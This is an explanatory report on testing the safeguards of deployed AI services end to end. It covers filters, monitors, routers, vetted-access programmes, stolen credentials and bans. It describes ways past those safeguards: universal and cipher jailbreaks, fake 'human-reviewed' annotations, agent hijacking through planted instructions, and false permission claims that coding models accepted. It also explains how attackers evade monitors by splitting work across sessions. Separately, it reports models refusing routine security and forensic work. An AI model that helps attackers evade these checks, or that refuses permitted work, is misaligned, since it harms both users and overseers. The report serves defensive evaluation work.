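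It would still be too early to drop the input filter, because it may stop a kind of attack that these testers didn't try, as the refusal prompt did in the study of seven safeguards. Even the complete set of layers needs a larger test to support the 5% claim. With 8 harmful-help successes in 200 requests, the true rate could be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. Meanwhile, the developer could try a less sensitive input filter and repeat steps 2 and 3.

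For step 4, the evaluator triggers each layer on purpose and compares what the user sees. Users can most easily identify the layer from the wording of the rejection, and its timing can be just as informative. An input filter can reject a message immediately, whereas an output filter may act only after part of the answer has appeared. If a service passes flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.1 on most interfaces, the user could also infer from a noticeable change in the answers that a filter was responsible.

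Testers should get this information even if users don't, because attackers may work it out themselves. OpenAI's outside testers had it for GPT-6 Astra. Hiding the reason does make things harder for honest users. A biologist who gets a vague rejection, for example, can't tell whether to rephrase the question or apply for vetted access. The developer can reduce this problem by giving every rejected user the same explanation of how to appeal or apply, whichever layer blocked the request.

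## Checking that safeguards work in the product as they did in the test

A developer can connect an effective filter to a product incorrectly. For example, uploaded files might bypass the filter, or the service might still answer when the filter crashes. Attack success rates from a test setup don't reveal such faults, and attacks on the finished product reveal them only by chance. A tester can find many of them with less effort by checking whether each safeguard runs, which content it receives and whether the product acts on its output. The inventory already records the intended differences between routes, so these checks are meant to find unintended ones.

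### What government testers found

In 2025, two government bodies tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic: the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. Both had far more access than an attacker has. OpenAI described the work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), and Anthropic did so in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

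| | OpenAI's biological safeguards (UK AISI) | Anthropic's filters (UK AISI and CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | Safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, from May 2025 | Several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Access | Prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies, the safety monitors' reasoning, and the option of switching off single safeguards | Prototypes, models with anything from no protection to full protection, design documents, known weaknesses and live filter scores |
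| Weaknesses | More than a dozen detailed reports | Five kinds, with no count |
| Repairs | Changes to the product, to policy enforcement and to filter training | Patches, better detection and one redesign |
| Pace | Meetings about once a week, no repair times | Daily contact in critical phases, no repair times |

OpenAI found end-to-end tests of the product as users encounter it especially useful. In these tests, UK AISI identified configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Better filters would not have helped, because the filters never ran on that content. OpenAI fixed the faults by changing the product's configuration. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, which OpenAI had to address by making the monitors more robust. OpenAI doesn't break down the reports by kind, so outsiders can't tell how common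 configuration faults were.

Most of the weaknesses Anthropic lists involve content its filters failed to recognise, such as requests disguised with ciphers. Testers exposed a more fundamental weakness with a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a way the filters missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of patching the one example. Another weakness resembles a configuration fault. False annotations in the text, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed it, could get content past the filters entirely, apparently because the filters relied on statements that anyone could write.

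These details come from the companies that own the products. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its testers had in-depth access, including non-public tools, but leaves the findings to the companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same. Neither includes its own count of the weaknesses or its own assessment of how serious they were.

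UK AISI's testers could read the monitors' reasoning and worked with account bans turned off. OpenAI points out that real attackers, without these advantages, would have found some of the failures much harder to discover. These advantages matter less for configuration faults, because an ordinary user can come across one by uploading a certain kind of file.

Reports from 2026 cover jailbreaks more than configuration. According to the security site Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and that OpenAI mitigated the ones it was told about. This second-hand account doesn't specify whether any of the attacks relied on a misconnected safeguard. UK AISI's access to models before release has also become less certain. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release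 Testing* reports that the institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It can still find faults afterwards, but customers may already be using the product by then.

### Software flaws around an agent

CAISI's work with OpenAI in July 2025 concerned a different harm, in which an attacker takes over another person's session. CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the software around the model in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. It at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because of other protections, but then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate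 the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

Separate tests could easily have missed this. A conventional security team might have closed the two vulnerabilities as unexploitable, and a team that tested only the model's resistance to planted instructions would not have looked at the software. The tester should therefore keep a list of software flaws dismissed as harmless and recheck each one, assuming an attacker already controls what the agent does next. If a dismissed flaw now gives the attacker something new, the earlier assessment was wrong. A similar flaw could let an attacker reach a model through someone else's vetted account, though this finding doesn't refute a claim about biological misuse.

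### Marker requests

A marker request is a harmless request that must trigger a known block, so a tester can check safeguards without asking for anything dangerous. Antivirus software has long been tested this way, with a harmless standard file that every product should report as a virus. For an AI service, the developer can choose a meaningless phrase and set every filter to block it. The tester then sends the phrase through every route. If an answer comes back, a safeguard on that route isn't connected properly.

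Simple text matching can catch a fixed phrase even if the trained filter has stopped working. The tester should therefore add some legitimate questions that the filter is known to block by mistake, which any false-positive test will supply. These questions test the trained filter itself. They also work on a reseller's filter, which nobody has set to recognise the phrase, though the tester has to collect a separate set for that filter. The model must answer these questions when no filter is present, or its own refusal could be mistaken for a block. Each marker also needs a control, a similar request that the service should answer, to check that the route isn't blocking everything.

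Some faults affect only a few requests, for instance because one server in a hundred still runs an old configuration. A single marker would miss that fault 99% of the time, and the tester would need about 300 markers for a 95% chance of detecting it.

A blocked marker shows that the filter ran, but it is no evidence that the filter recognises harm. An answered marker is much more informative, because it means the filter's test score doesn't apply to that route until someone finds the fault.

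### Requests and content that never reach the filter

A product's documentation often shows where to look first for gaps in its safeguards. API7 sells software that sits between a company's applications and the AI models they use. Its documentation lists several services, including image generation and messages between agents, for which the software checks inputs but not outputs. In live sessions, it checks text but relays binary data, the form in which audio usually travels, without examining the content. Some of these gaps are harmless because the service produces no answer to screen, as when it turns text into lists of numbers for a search engine. Live voice conversations do include answers, and a marker spoken aloud would test whether the product screens them.

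According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the filters on its Azure cloud cover all the AI models Microsoft sells directly except audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. That exception matters little for weapons misuse, since a transcript contains only what the speaker already said.

A filter can also run on a request without checking all of it. In October 2024, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, Azure's filters checked the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They checked documents for hidden instructions only if the customer had turned on that option and marked each document with tags. Microsoft may have changed this since, but other services can have the same problem. The tester should put the marker in every place the model takes text from: the first message, the latest one, the system prompt, an uploaded file and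 the result of a tool. If the service blocks the marker in a message but answers when it is in a file, the filter isn't checking files.

To test the output filter, the tester needs a separate marker that appears only in the answer. When an application displays an Azure answer as the model writes it, the user receives each segment as soon as it is complete, until the filter detects something. The tester should save everything that arrives before the block, because a log that records the answer as "filtered" doesn't show how much the user had already received. If an application requests several answers at once, the filter can remove one and release the others, so the tester has to inspect each of them.

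### Thresholds and failures

Azure's filters rate content as safe, low, medium or high in severity. By default, Microsoft blocks content rated medium or high. Customers can change the threshold, and in the 2024 version approved customers could also choose a setting called "annotate only", which rates content but blocks nothing. A tester who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the filter was working, and would miss that responses rated high still contained the answer.

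To check a threshold, the tester needs markers just above and just below it. A marker far above the threshold would be blocked even if the setting were much too lenient. The tester should also compare the current settings for each deployment with those from the original test. Microsoft explains that Azure customers create a custom filter and then choose which deployments to attach it to. A carefully configured filter may therefore not be attached to the deployment that matters.

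Ratings can change even when the customer's settings stay the same. In early 2026, a customer posting as jaehyung1.lee reported that Azure was giving lower severity ratings to content it had previously blocked. The customer couldn't tell whether the filter had become more accurate, less sensitive or temporarily faulty, and asked whether Microsoft kept a history of configuration changes. Dated marker results would have shown when the change happened and which kinds of content it affected, though not what caused it.

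The next fault appears only when something breaks. If Azure's filtering system is down or takes too long, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft. Engineers call this failing open. The response carries the ordinary code for success, and the only sign of trouble is an error message in one field, which Microsoft advises customers to check. (The instructions gave that field a slightly different name in 2024, so a program that looks for the wrong name would never find the error.)

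Failing open can be a sensible choice for a filter against bad language, because otherwise a brief fault would stop every customer's application. It is harder to justify for a filter against weapons content. If the filter fails to run on 0.1% of requests at random, an attacker who sends the same request 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through unfiltered, unless the service bans the account first.

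To find this fault, the developer switches off or slows down each safeguard in a copy of the service, and the tester sends a marker. An outside tester who can't do that can still send markers when the service is busy and search the responses for error messages. In the example, the results might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Route | Marker in a message | Marker in a file | Marker in the answer | Marker while filters are off |
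|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Programmers' interface | Blocked | Answered | Blocked | Answered |
| Cloud reseller | Blocked | Answered | Answered | Not tested |
| Laboratory assistant | Blocked | Answered | Answered | Answered |

A tester who only typed markers into messages would have passed all four routes. The reseller's result for answers was expected, because the inventory lists no output filter there. The laboratory assistant's result for answers is a fault, because the assistant relies on the output filter of the programmers' interface. That filter works when customers use the interface directly, so the assistant probably receives its answers some other way. The assistant's problem with files may come from the interface, in which case one repair would fix the file problem in both.

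### Matching each verdict to the right request

A large service processes many users' requests together in a batch, and when one request finishes, another takes its place. A monitor that reads the model's activations therefore receives a table of numbers with one row per request, and the same row can belong to different requests over time. If the software matches a row to the wrong request, a harmful answer can receive the verdict meant for a harmless one.

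In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built a system to prevent this and tested whether it worked. They took the design from the Linux operating system, in which one shared mechanism enforces security decisions and separate modules supply the rules. In their system, the shared mechanism keeps each request's evidence with that request, runs the checks the policy requires, and releases an answer only if those checks allow it. They call these three functions together "mediation".

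To test the first duty, they sent each of 852 prompts twice through shared batches, so that requests kept changing rows, and repeated this with different monitors and policies. In 37,488 runs, no evidence or decision reached the wrong request. They then deliberately broke the system, without changing the detectors or rules, by storing evidence by row instead of by request and no longer clearing it when a new request arrived. Under a policy that checks the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), 904 of 1,704 decisions changed. The system released 878 responses that it had previously refused to prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

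The 878 wrong decisions were not necessarily successful attacks. With no policy in force, the model gave harmful answers to 39.4% of HarmBench prompts, so many of the released responses were probably harmless. A second policy checks once, after 64 tokens, and first verifies that the monitor has run. It refused the affected requests instead of releasing the responses.

An attack success rate can fail to reveal a fault that assigns a filter's verdicts to the wrong requests. If testers send requests one at a time, there are no other requests to confuse them with. The fault can also go unnoticed when testers send many requests together, because most test requests are harmful. Suppose a filter flags 190 of 200 harmful requests, and a fault moves every verdict to the next request. The service still blocks 190 of the 200, so the measured block rate stays at 95%. In ordinary traffic, the request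 after a harmful one nearly always comes from an honest user, so that user gets the refusal and the harmful request gets an answer.

Zhang and colleagues also checked what happens when the monitor doesn't run. Servers save time by reusing earlier calculations and replaying recorded steps, and these shortcuts can skip a monitor without a visible error. The researchers removed the monitor's readings from 384 requests after the system had started, and dropped a single reading from 32 more. All 416 requests received a fixed refusal. In another test, they confirmed that the system correctly recorded which answers had ended before the check at 64 tokens. A service with such a check needs a rule for short answers, and the tester should include markers that produce short answers.

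A tester can run a simpler version on a real service by sending hundreds of markers and harmless requests of varied lengths at the same time, then comparing each result with the result of sending the same request alone. If the service answers a marker or refuses a harmless request, that suggests it mixed up the verdicts. The markers should be clear cases, because the rest of the batch slightly affects the arithmetic and can change a decision without a mediation fault. Under normal settings, two copies of the same prompt received different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs for this reason.

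Good mediation doesn't improve the detectors. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, the policy with the single check cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 39.4% to 3.3%, while wrongful refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. None of those attacks adapted to the monitor. The system also ran small models on one processor and doesn't yet support models split across several, as large ones usually are. The experiment therefore shows that the fault is possible and serious, but not that any commercial service has it. Reports on activation monitors in commercial use don't describe how the services handle these duties, so a customer would have to ask the provider.

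### When another model answers

Some services choose a model for each request. A router may send risky requests to a safer model, or a filter may pass flagged requests to an older one, as on most interfaces to Claude Fable 5.1. The basic check is to send some requests that should trigger the switch and some that shouldn't, then use the developer's logs to identify which model and settings produced each answer. If an untested configuration produced any of the answers, the test's coverage was incomplete, even if those answers were harmless.

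A router can also work as designed and still choose badly, because real requests differ from those used to tune it. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured this with published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Their router predicted from a request's text how likely each model was to give a harmful answer, then picked the model with the lowest risk. In one test, they split the requests at random, so the tuning data included every category. In the other, they held back whole categories from tuning.

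They scored the predictions by how often the router gives a higher risk to a request that a model answers harmfully than to one that it answers safely. Guessing would score 50%. The router scored about 86% on familiar categories and 65% on new ones. After tuning for new categories, it mostly stopped choosing between models and sent everything to one. These are the results for new categories with all 44 models available:

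| Who answers | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| The best single model for each test set, picked with hindsight | 0% |
| The router's choice | 8.2% |
| The best single model on the tuning data | 11.3% |

Nobody running a service could match the first row, because that requires knowing the test results in advance. Bhatti and Vaddina mainly object that some evaluations compare routers with this standard, which makes the routers look worse than any real alternative. The last row matters more for someone judging a deployed service. The model that looked safest during tuning gave harmful answers to about one in nine requests of a new kind, though for each new set of requests some other model gave none.

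The size of this effect is uncertain. The gap between the first and last rows is 11.3 points when two automated graders are combined to judge whether an answer is harmful, but only 1.2 points under one of them alone. Copyright requests also account for much of the difference between the random and held-out tests. Only three of seven safety datasets met the researchers' preregistered test for a larger loss under new categories.

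In one dataset from the same study, agents read material containing planted instructions. Harm occurred in 0.4% of runs where the agent remarked on the instructions and in 63% of runs where it didn't. A service might therefore hand the task to a second model whenever the first makes no such remark. An attacker could cut GPT-5.4's rate of remarks from 22.6% to 3.0% by choosing among existing attack templates. In the study's simulation, built from recorded runs, this raised harm with some fallback models and lowered it with others, because the attack sent more tasks to the second model, which was sometimes the safer of the two. A detector's score doesn't show whether harm rose or fell, so the tester has to score the final answer or action.

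Developers can reduce the difference between test and real traffic by testing on real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and estimated how often the new replies contained disallowed content. This method covers ordinary use better than invented prompts can, but it covers new attackers poorly because the conversations come from people who were using the older model, which also wrote the earlier replies.

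For attacks, the tester can copy the study's second method by keeping one kind of harm or one family of attacks out of all tuning and using it only in the final test. Protection can vary greatly between kinds of harm. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes on other harmful categories. If a service's score is much lower on the held-back category, its earlier score applies only to the kinds of request the developer had prepared for.

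## Testing account controls, restricted access and monitoring

A jailbreak test usually starts after login, on an ordinary account. A real attacker may have a credential stolen from a vetted user, or an exemption that the developer granted by mistake. Either way, the attacker faces weaker safeguards than the ones tested and may not need a jailbreak. A banned attacker may also continue from a new account. An evaluation of the whole service therefore has to cover account controls, and the AI Security Institute suggests that developers list them in the same safeguards plan as their filters.

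Account controls are slower to test than filters. A tester can send a filter thousands of prompts in a day, but an application for vetted access needs a real person with real documents, and the answer may take weeks.

### Approving the right people

A developer that restricts access may approve unqualified applicants or reject qualified ones. To measure the rate of wrong approvals, it can have people who don't meet the criteria apply, without telling the reviewers that the applications are tests. If it rejects 59 out of 59 such applications, it can be 95% confident that the wrong-approval rate is below about 5%.

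That rate is per application, and a rejected applicant may try again. According to *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's help page for its vetted-access scheme in cybersecurity, applicants can reapply after seven days. If each application had an independent 5% chance of approval, someone who applied ten times over about nine weeks would have about a 40% chance of getting in. The chance is lower if reviewers remember earlier rejections, and higher if the applicant learns from those rejections which evidence to fake. Test applicants should therefore keep reapplying, and the evaluator should report the share who eventually get in.

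Tests of restricted access should also record how many qualified applicants the developer rejects and how long the others wait. Anthropic aims to answer applicants for its lowest tier within two days and those for the next tier within two weeks, although high demand is delaying answers for the higher of the two.

The evaluator also has to repeat the jailbreak tests in the approved configuration, to find out what an approval allows, and count the people who can use that configuration. On Anthropic's Team plans, one approval covers every user in the organisation, so one wrong approval could give a whole group access.

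### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI started its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers in October 2026. The table summarises the two companies' help pages.

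| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Blue and Red, with separate approval | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access |
| Proof of identity | Identity check for individuals, separate process for organisations | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, plus registration details for organisations |
| Proof of work | Varies by type of customer | A description of the work; for Red Team Access, also evidence such as accreditation or past test reports |
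| Login security | At least one physical security key for individuals | Multi-factor login and frequent replacement of keys, with stricter rules for higher tiers |
| Extra oversight | For the GPT-6 Cyber model, approved network addresses only | Stored data and human review of automated flags, by default |
| Remaining limits | Blocks on requests that look high-risk | Bans on denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data, among others |

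The access an approval grants can change quickly. According to OpenAI's help page, GPT-6 Astra now keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, and users need Red for reduced refusals. Astra's earlier result of 92% on exploit tasks under Blue would therefore overstate what a thief could do with it on a stolen Blue account today. Blue still reduces refusals on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

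Anthropic, by contrast, has widened access to Claude Mythos 5.1. In September, only certain US organisations could get the model. Every tier of the access programme now includes it, and individuals with a paid subscription can apply for the lowest tier. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a stolen account from this programme wouldn't help the attacker in the biology example.

Anthropic compensates for the looser filters with closer oversight. It requires most participants to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse, and people review the automated flags by default. But an organisation that already has an exemption from data storage can keep that exemption for internal work. This configuration relaxes the filters and leaves reviewers fewer records to examine later, so it needs its own row in the inventory and its own test. Anthropic is also developing Enterprise Frontier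 Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this system as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Running the same seeded sessions with and without stored data would show how much detection the new system preserves.

Some requirements rely on customers to report truthfully. For example, Anthropic asks organisations that want Red Team Access to attest that they carry out background checks. Its developer console enforces other requirements by keeping access off until the customer's settings comply. An evaluator should try to turn on access with a forbidden setting, and ask how often anyone checks the attestations.

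Verification can itself fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. Its help page doesn't include the number of accounts or the nature of the fault, so readers can't tell whether anyone unqualified gained access. OpenAI did give two outside testers, US CAISI and UK AISI, access to a restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

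### Complaints from legitimate users

Many complaints come from users without approval who were doing routine security work. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked after asking Claude Code to find interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git, a common programming tool. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a block during the analysis of a worm that was targeting Claude Code. The refusal included a link to the verification programme.

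A link to apply for access doesn't help someone who needs an answer within the hour. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response, according to a newsletter from Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group. Even a two-day review of an access application would have been too slow unless the company had applied before the attack.

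Safeguards can block approved users too. Fintable (2026) posted an email in which Anthropic's safeguards team explains to approved users how to report suspected false positives. The team asks them to check first that they are using the right account and that their work is within the approved scope. Anthropic warns on its help page that allowed work may still trigger refusals, and OpenAI gives a similar warning.

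These accounts show that legitimate requests get blocked, but not how often, because people whose requests go through rarely write about it. An evaluator could give approved defenders a fixed set of real tasks and record how many they finish and how much time they lose to applications and appeals. A low false-positive rate among approved users would not show that the system serves defenders well if most qualified people never got approval.

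### Stolen and shared credentials

An identity check at sign-up does not stop an attacker who uses someone else's account. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over the abuse of generative AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service. It named four of the alleged developers in February 2025. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members of the group collected customer credentials exposed in public sources, altered what the services could do, and resold access with instructions for producing harmful content. Buyers used this access to make, among other things, sexual images of celebrities without their consent. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on.

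This account comes from the company that brought the lawsuit, and it doesn't give the share of misuse that involved stolen accounts. But it describes a trade in which people could make harmful requests without stealing anything or knowing how to bypass a safeguard. A security claim about an attacker with $5,000 should therefore consider what that attacker could buy.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documentation it had viewed. Fortune (April 2026), citing Bloomberg, added that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access.

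In a statement quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. Many outlets covered the story, but their details come from Bloomberg, so the number of articles adds little confirmation. The reported access is credible, but its extent is uncertain.

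The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, it kept to simple tasks such as building websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. A monitor for harmful content would not flag those conversations. Detecting this kind of intrusion requires checking who is using the model, for example by comparing active accounts with the list of approved people. The reports don't show that anyone obtained harmful help, but they are a reason to test assumptions like the one in the example's claim, that no insider helps the attacker.

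Evaluators can measure several things about credentials:

- **Theft.** The developer posts a test credential that opens nothing but records each use, and times how long its staff take to find and cancel it. In May 2025, Anthropic described paying outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials, and this would test such a service.
- **Sharing.** Several testers use one approved account from different places, and the evaluator records whether anyone notices.
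- **Lifetime.** The evaluator checks how long a stolen credential keeps working. If a customer replaces its keys every seven days, a key stolen at a random moment has three and a half days left on average. A thief who can still read the place where the customer stores its keys will simply take the next one.

OpenAI's physical security keys hold a secret that can't be copied, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. But the owner can still lend the key to someone or make harmful requests themselves.

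### Attackers who claimed to have permission

Some attackers don't need a vetted account because the model complies when they claim to have permission. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs and other files that attackers had left behind while using AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time, the attackers simply claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. Some said they owned the target system, and others described the job as a security competition or a bug hunt that a company had invited, but Talos found no disguises more sophisticated than these.

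The models didn't always comply. Some asked for proof of authorisation, and one refused to run an exploit against a company's live website without written permission. The same user got help in other conversations after briefly claiming to own the site. In another case, a model began to resist only after it had supplied the basic tool for flooding websites with traffic. One attacker switched from a model that kept refusing to one without safeguards.

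Talos calls its collection significant and gives counts for individual cases, such as 64 sessions from one operator, but it gives no total number of attackers, conversations or requests. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had exposed the files online by accident. The sample therefore leaves out anyone who did not expose their logs, and it may underrepresent people who quickly gave up after a refusal. Talos also chose its published cases to cover a range of activities. "Most of the time" therefore describes only these files and is not a success rate for attackers in general or a basis for ranking the models.

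Talos couldn't always distinguish a criminal from a security tester with a real client, so some of the compliance may have been correct. Files from an attacker's computer also may not show whether the provider later flagged or banned the account.

Even so, the logs are good evidence that unverified claims sometimes work in real products, and an evaluator can measure how much they matter. Testers can send the same requests from an ordinary account with no claim, an ordinary account that claims permission, and a verified account. Suppose the model helps with 10%, 70% and 75% of the requests, respectively. The identity check then protects very little, because an attacker can get nearly as much help by falsely claiming permission. If the model helps with only 12% of requests when the claim is unverified, the check matters a great deal, and so does the security of the verified accounts.

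### How much misuse monitoring catches

Monitoring can catch what the other controls miss, but "detected" can mean several things. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes several possible responses to suspicious activity, including blocking the output, sending the request to a less capable model and escalating the case for enforcement. An evaluator should record when the system raised a flag, when someone reviewed it and when the attacker lost access.

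A developer can't calculate its detection rate from the misuse it has caught, because it doesn't know how much it missed. It needs seeded sessions, in which testers carry out known harmful tasks on live accounts without the reviewers' knowledge.

Suppose such a test finds that the monitor detects 20% of harmful sessions. If detections are independent, an attacker has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting through five sessions undetected, and about a 1% chance of getting through twenty. Under that assumption, even a weak monitor is very likely to catch a persistent attacker.

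That conclusion assumes that detection in one session is independent of detection in another, which is doubtful because an attacker who has found a way to look harmless will probably use it every time. Suppose half of attackers are careful, and the monitor detects 2% of their sessions and 38% of the other attackers' sessions. The average is still 20%. In the most extreme case, the monitor detects every session by one attacker in five and none by the others.

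| Sessions | Undetected if independent | Half careful, half careless | Same attackers always escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| 20 | 1% | 33% | 80% |

A test that reports only the share of sessions detected doesn't show how many testers were detected. If ten testers run 20 sessions each and the monitor flags 40 of the 200, the rate is 20%, but all 40 flags could belong to two testers. The evaluator should therefore report results for each tester. A monitor that combines evidence from several sessions may detect more than one that judges each session alone, because a job that looks innocent in pieces may look suspicious as a whole. Talos saw attackers split risky work across sessions and files, so testers should divide some of the seeded tasks in this way.

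Slow review weakens monitoring further. Suppose the attacker needs five sessions and runs one a day, and a flagged session leads to a ban three days later, before that day's session. Only a flag on day one or two can then prevent the fifth session, so the attacker's chance of finishing is 64% (0.8²) with independent detections and 67% with the mixture of careful and careless attackers. If the ban took effect before the next session, the chance with independent detections would be 41% (0.8⁴). This is higher than the 33% chance of avoiding a flag in all five sessions, because a flag on the last session comes too late to stop anything. An attacker who runs all five in one afternoon will finish before a reviewer opens the first case, unless an automated system acts sooner.

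Review is often slow because harmful sessions are rare, so most flags are false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 20% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers receive 20 harmful sessions and about 1,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, that is about 170 hours of work a day. A more sensitive monitor would catch more harmful sessions but lengthen the queue, which could let more attackers finish before their sessions are reviewed. The evaluator should run the seeded sessions while reviewers have their normal workload, since testing in a quiet week would understate the delay.

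### Returning after a ban

The protection a ban provides depends on how much time and money an attacker needs to regain access. Clymer and colleagues' proposal to have a separate team study this question is a good way to measure it. The developer bans the testers' accounts, gives the testers a fixed budget, and records how many regain access and how many hours of work, days of waiting and how much money each tester spent. Working hours and waiting days should be recorded separately because an attacker who waits a week for a new account can do other things during that week.

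Whether a banned user can return depends on what the developer banned. In April 2025, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the identity check OpenAI then used for its developer interface verified organisations, not individual users. If a developer bans only the organisation, the same person may return through another one. Daybreak's checks on individuals could close that gap for vetted access, but they don't apply to ordinary accounts. The team should therefore test whether a banned person can return through another organisation or with an ordinary account, and whether someone banned from one product can still use the others.

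When a developer bans a stolen account, the customer who owns it loses service, while the thief moves on to the next stolen credential. Some testers should therefore start with credentials for several accounts, so that the evaluator can see whether the developer connects the accounts or has to detect the same person again each time.

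## Estimating the security of the whole system from separate tests

Separate tests give an evaluator one result for each access route, and the evaluator has to combine them to judge the whole service. An attacker needs only one route and, if free to choose, will take the easiest, so misusing the service is only as hard as misusing it through that route.

### The cheapest route sets the cost

Suppose tests show that the developer's chat app costs at least $10,000 to break, the programmers' interface at least $2,000 and the cloud reseller at least $150. An attacker can send every request through the reseller, however few other people use it, so the relevant figure is $150, which is below the attacker's $5,000 budget in the example's claim. If the app carries 90% of the traffic, the interface 9% and the reseller 1%, the average weighted by traffic is about $9,180, which would wrongly suggest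 that the tests support the claim.

The two figures also reward different repairs:

| | Traffic-weighted average | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $9,182 | $150 |
| Chat app raised to $20,000 | $18,182 | $150 |
| Reseller raised to $2,000 | $9,200 | $2,000 |

Doubling the cost of breaking the app nearly doubles the traffic-weighted average but doesn't stop the attacker, who can still use the reseller's route. Strengthening that route barely changes the average but makes the service about 13 times as expensive to attack. The traffic-weighted average is better suited to measuring harms from many casual users.

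A search that finds nothing gives a lower bound on an attacker's cost, while a working attack gives an upper bound. If testers also had an attack on the reseller that cost them $400, the true cost of breaking the service would be at most $400. It would be at least $150 only if the three routes were the only ones and attackers gained nothing by combining them. A fourth, untested route can't raise that minimum. If the route cost $50,000 to break, the minimum would stay the same, but if it cost $20, the minimum would fall to $20. Until someone tests that route or gives a good reason to think it is secure, the evaluator has no lower bound above zero for the whole service.

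### When attackers miss the cheapest route

Real attackers don't always know which route is weakest, but this gives the service only limited protection. Suppose the reseller's route breaks at $150. An attacker who spreads money evenly over the three routes, a few dollars at a time, will break it after spending at most $450. In general, this method costs at most the lowest cost multiplied by the number of routes. If there were 200 third-party products and only one was that weak, the limit would be $30,000. That would protect the service substantially, but only until someone posted the name of the weak product online.

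Some attackers don't already have access to the cheapest route. If the $150 route accepts only vetted customers and a stolen account sells for $1,000, using that route costs $1,150 in total, which is still the cheapest option. If the account sells for $5,000, the programmers' interface becomes the cheapest at $2,000. The evaluator should therefore add the cost of getting and keeping access to each route before comparing them, and leave out any route whose model can't provide the help in question.

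The cost of an attack also depends on the attacker's skill. Cisco Talos found that novices in its collection of attackers' logs had limited success, while advanced users got sophisticated work out of the models. A route that costs an expert $150 might cost a novice $5,000 in failed attempts. If a claim covers both kinds of attacker, the evaluator needs a separate minimum cost for each.

### What a test that finds nothing supports

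If a tester draws 1,000 attacks at random from a pool and they all fail, up to 0.3% of the pool could still work, at 95% confidence. If a share *p* of the pool works and the draws are independent, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

This bound implies a minimum expected search cost for an attacker. If at most 0.3% of the pool works, an attacker who draws from it at random needs at least 333 trials on average, which comes to at least $10,000 at $30 a trial.

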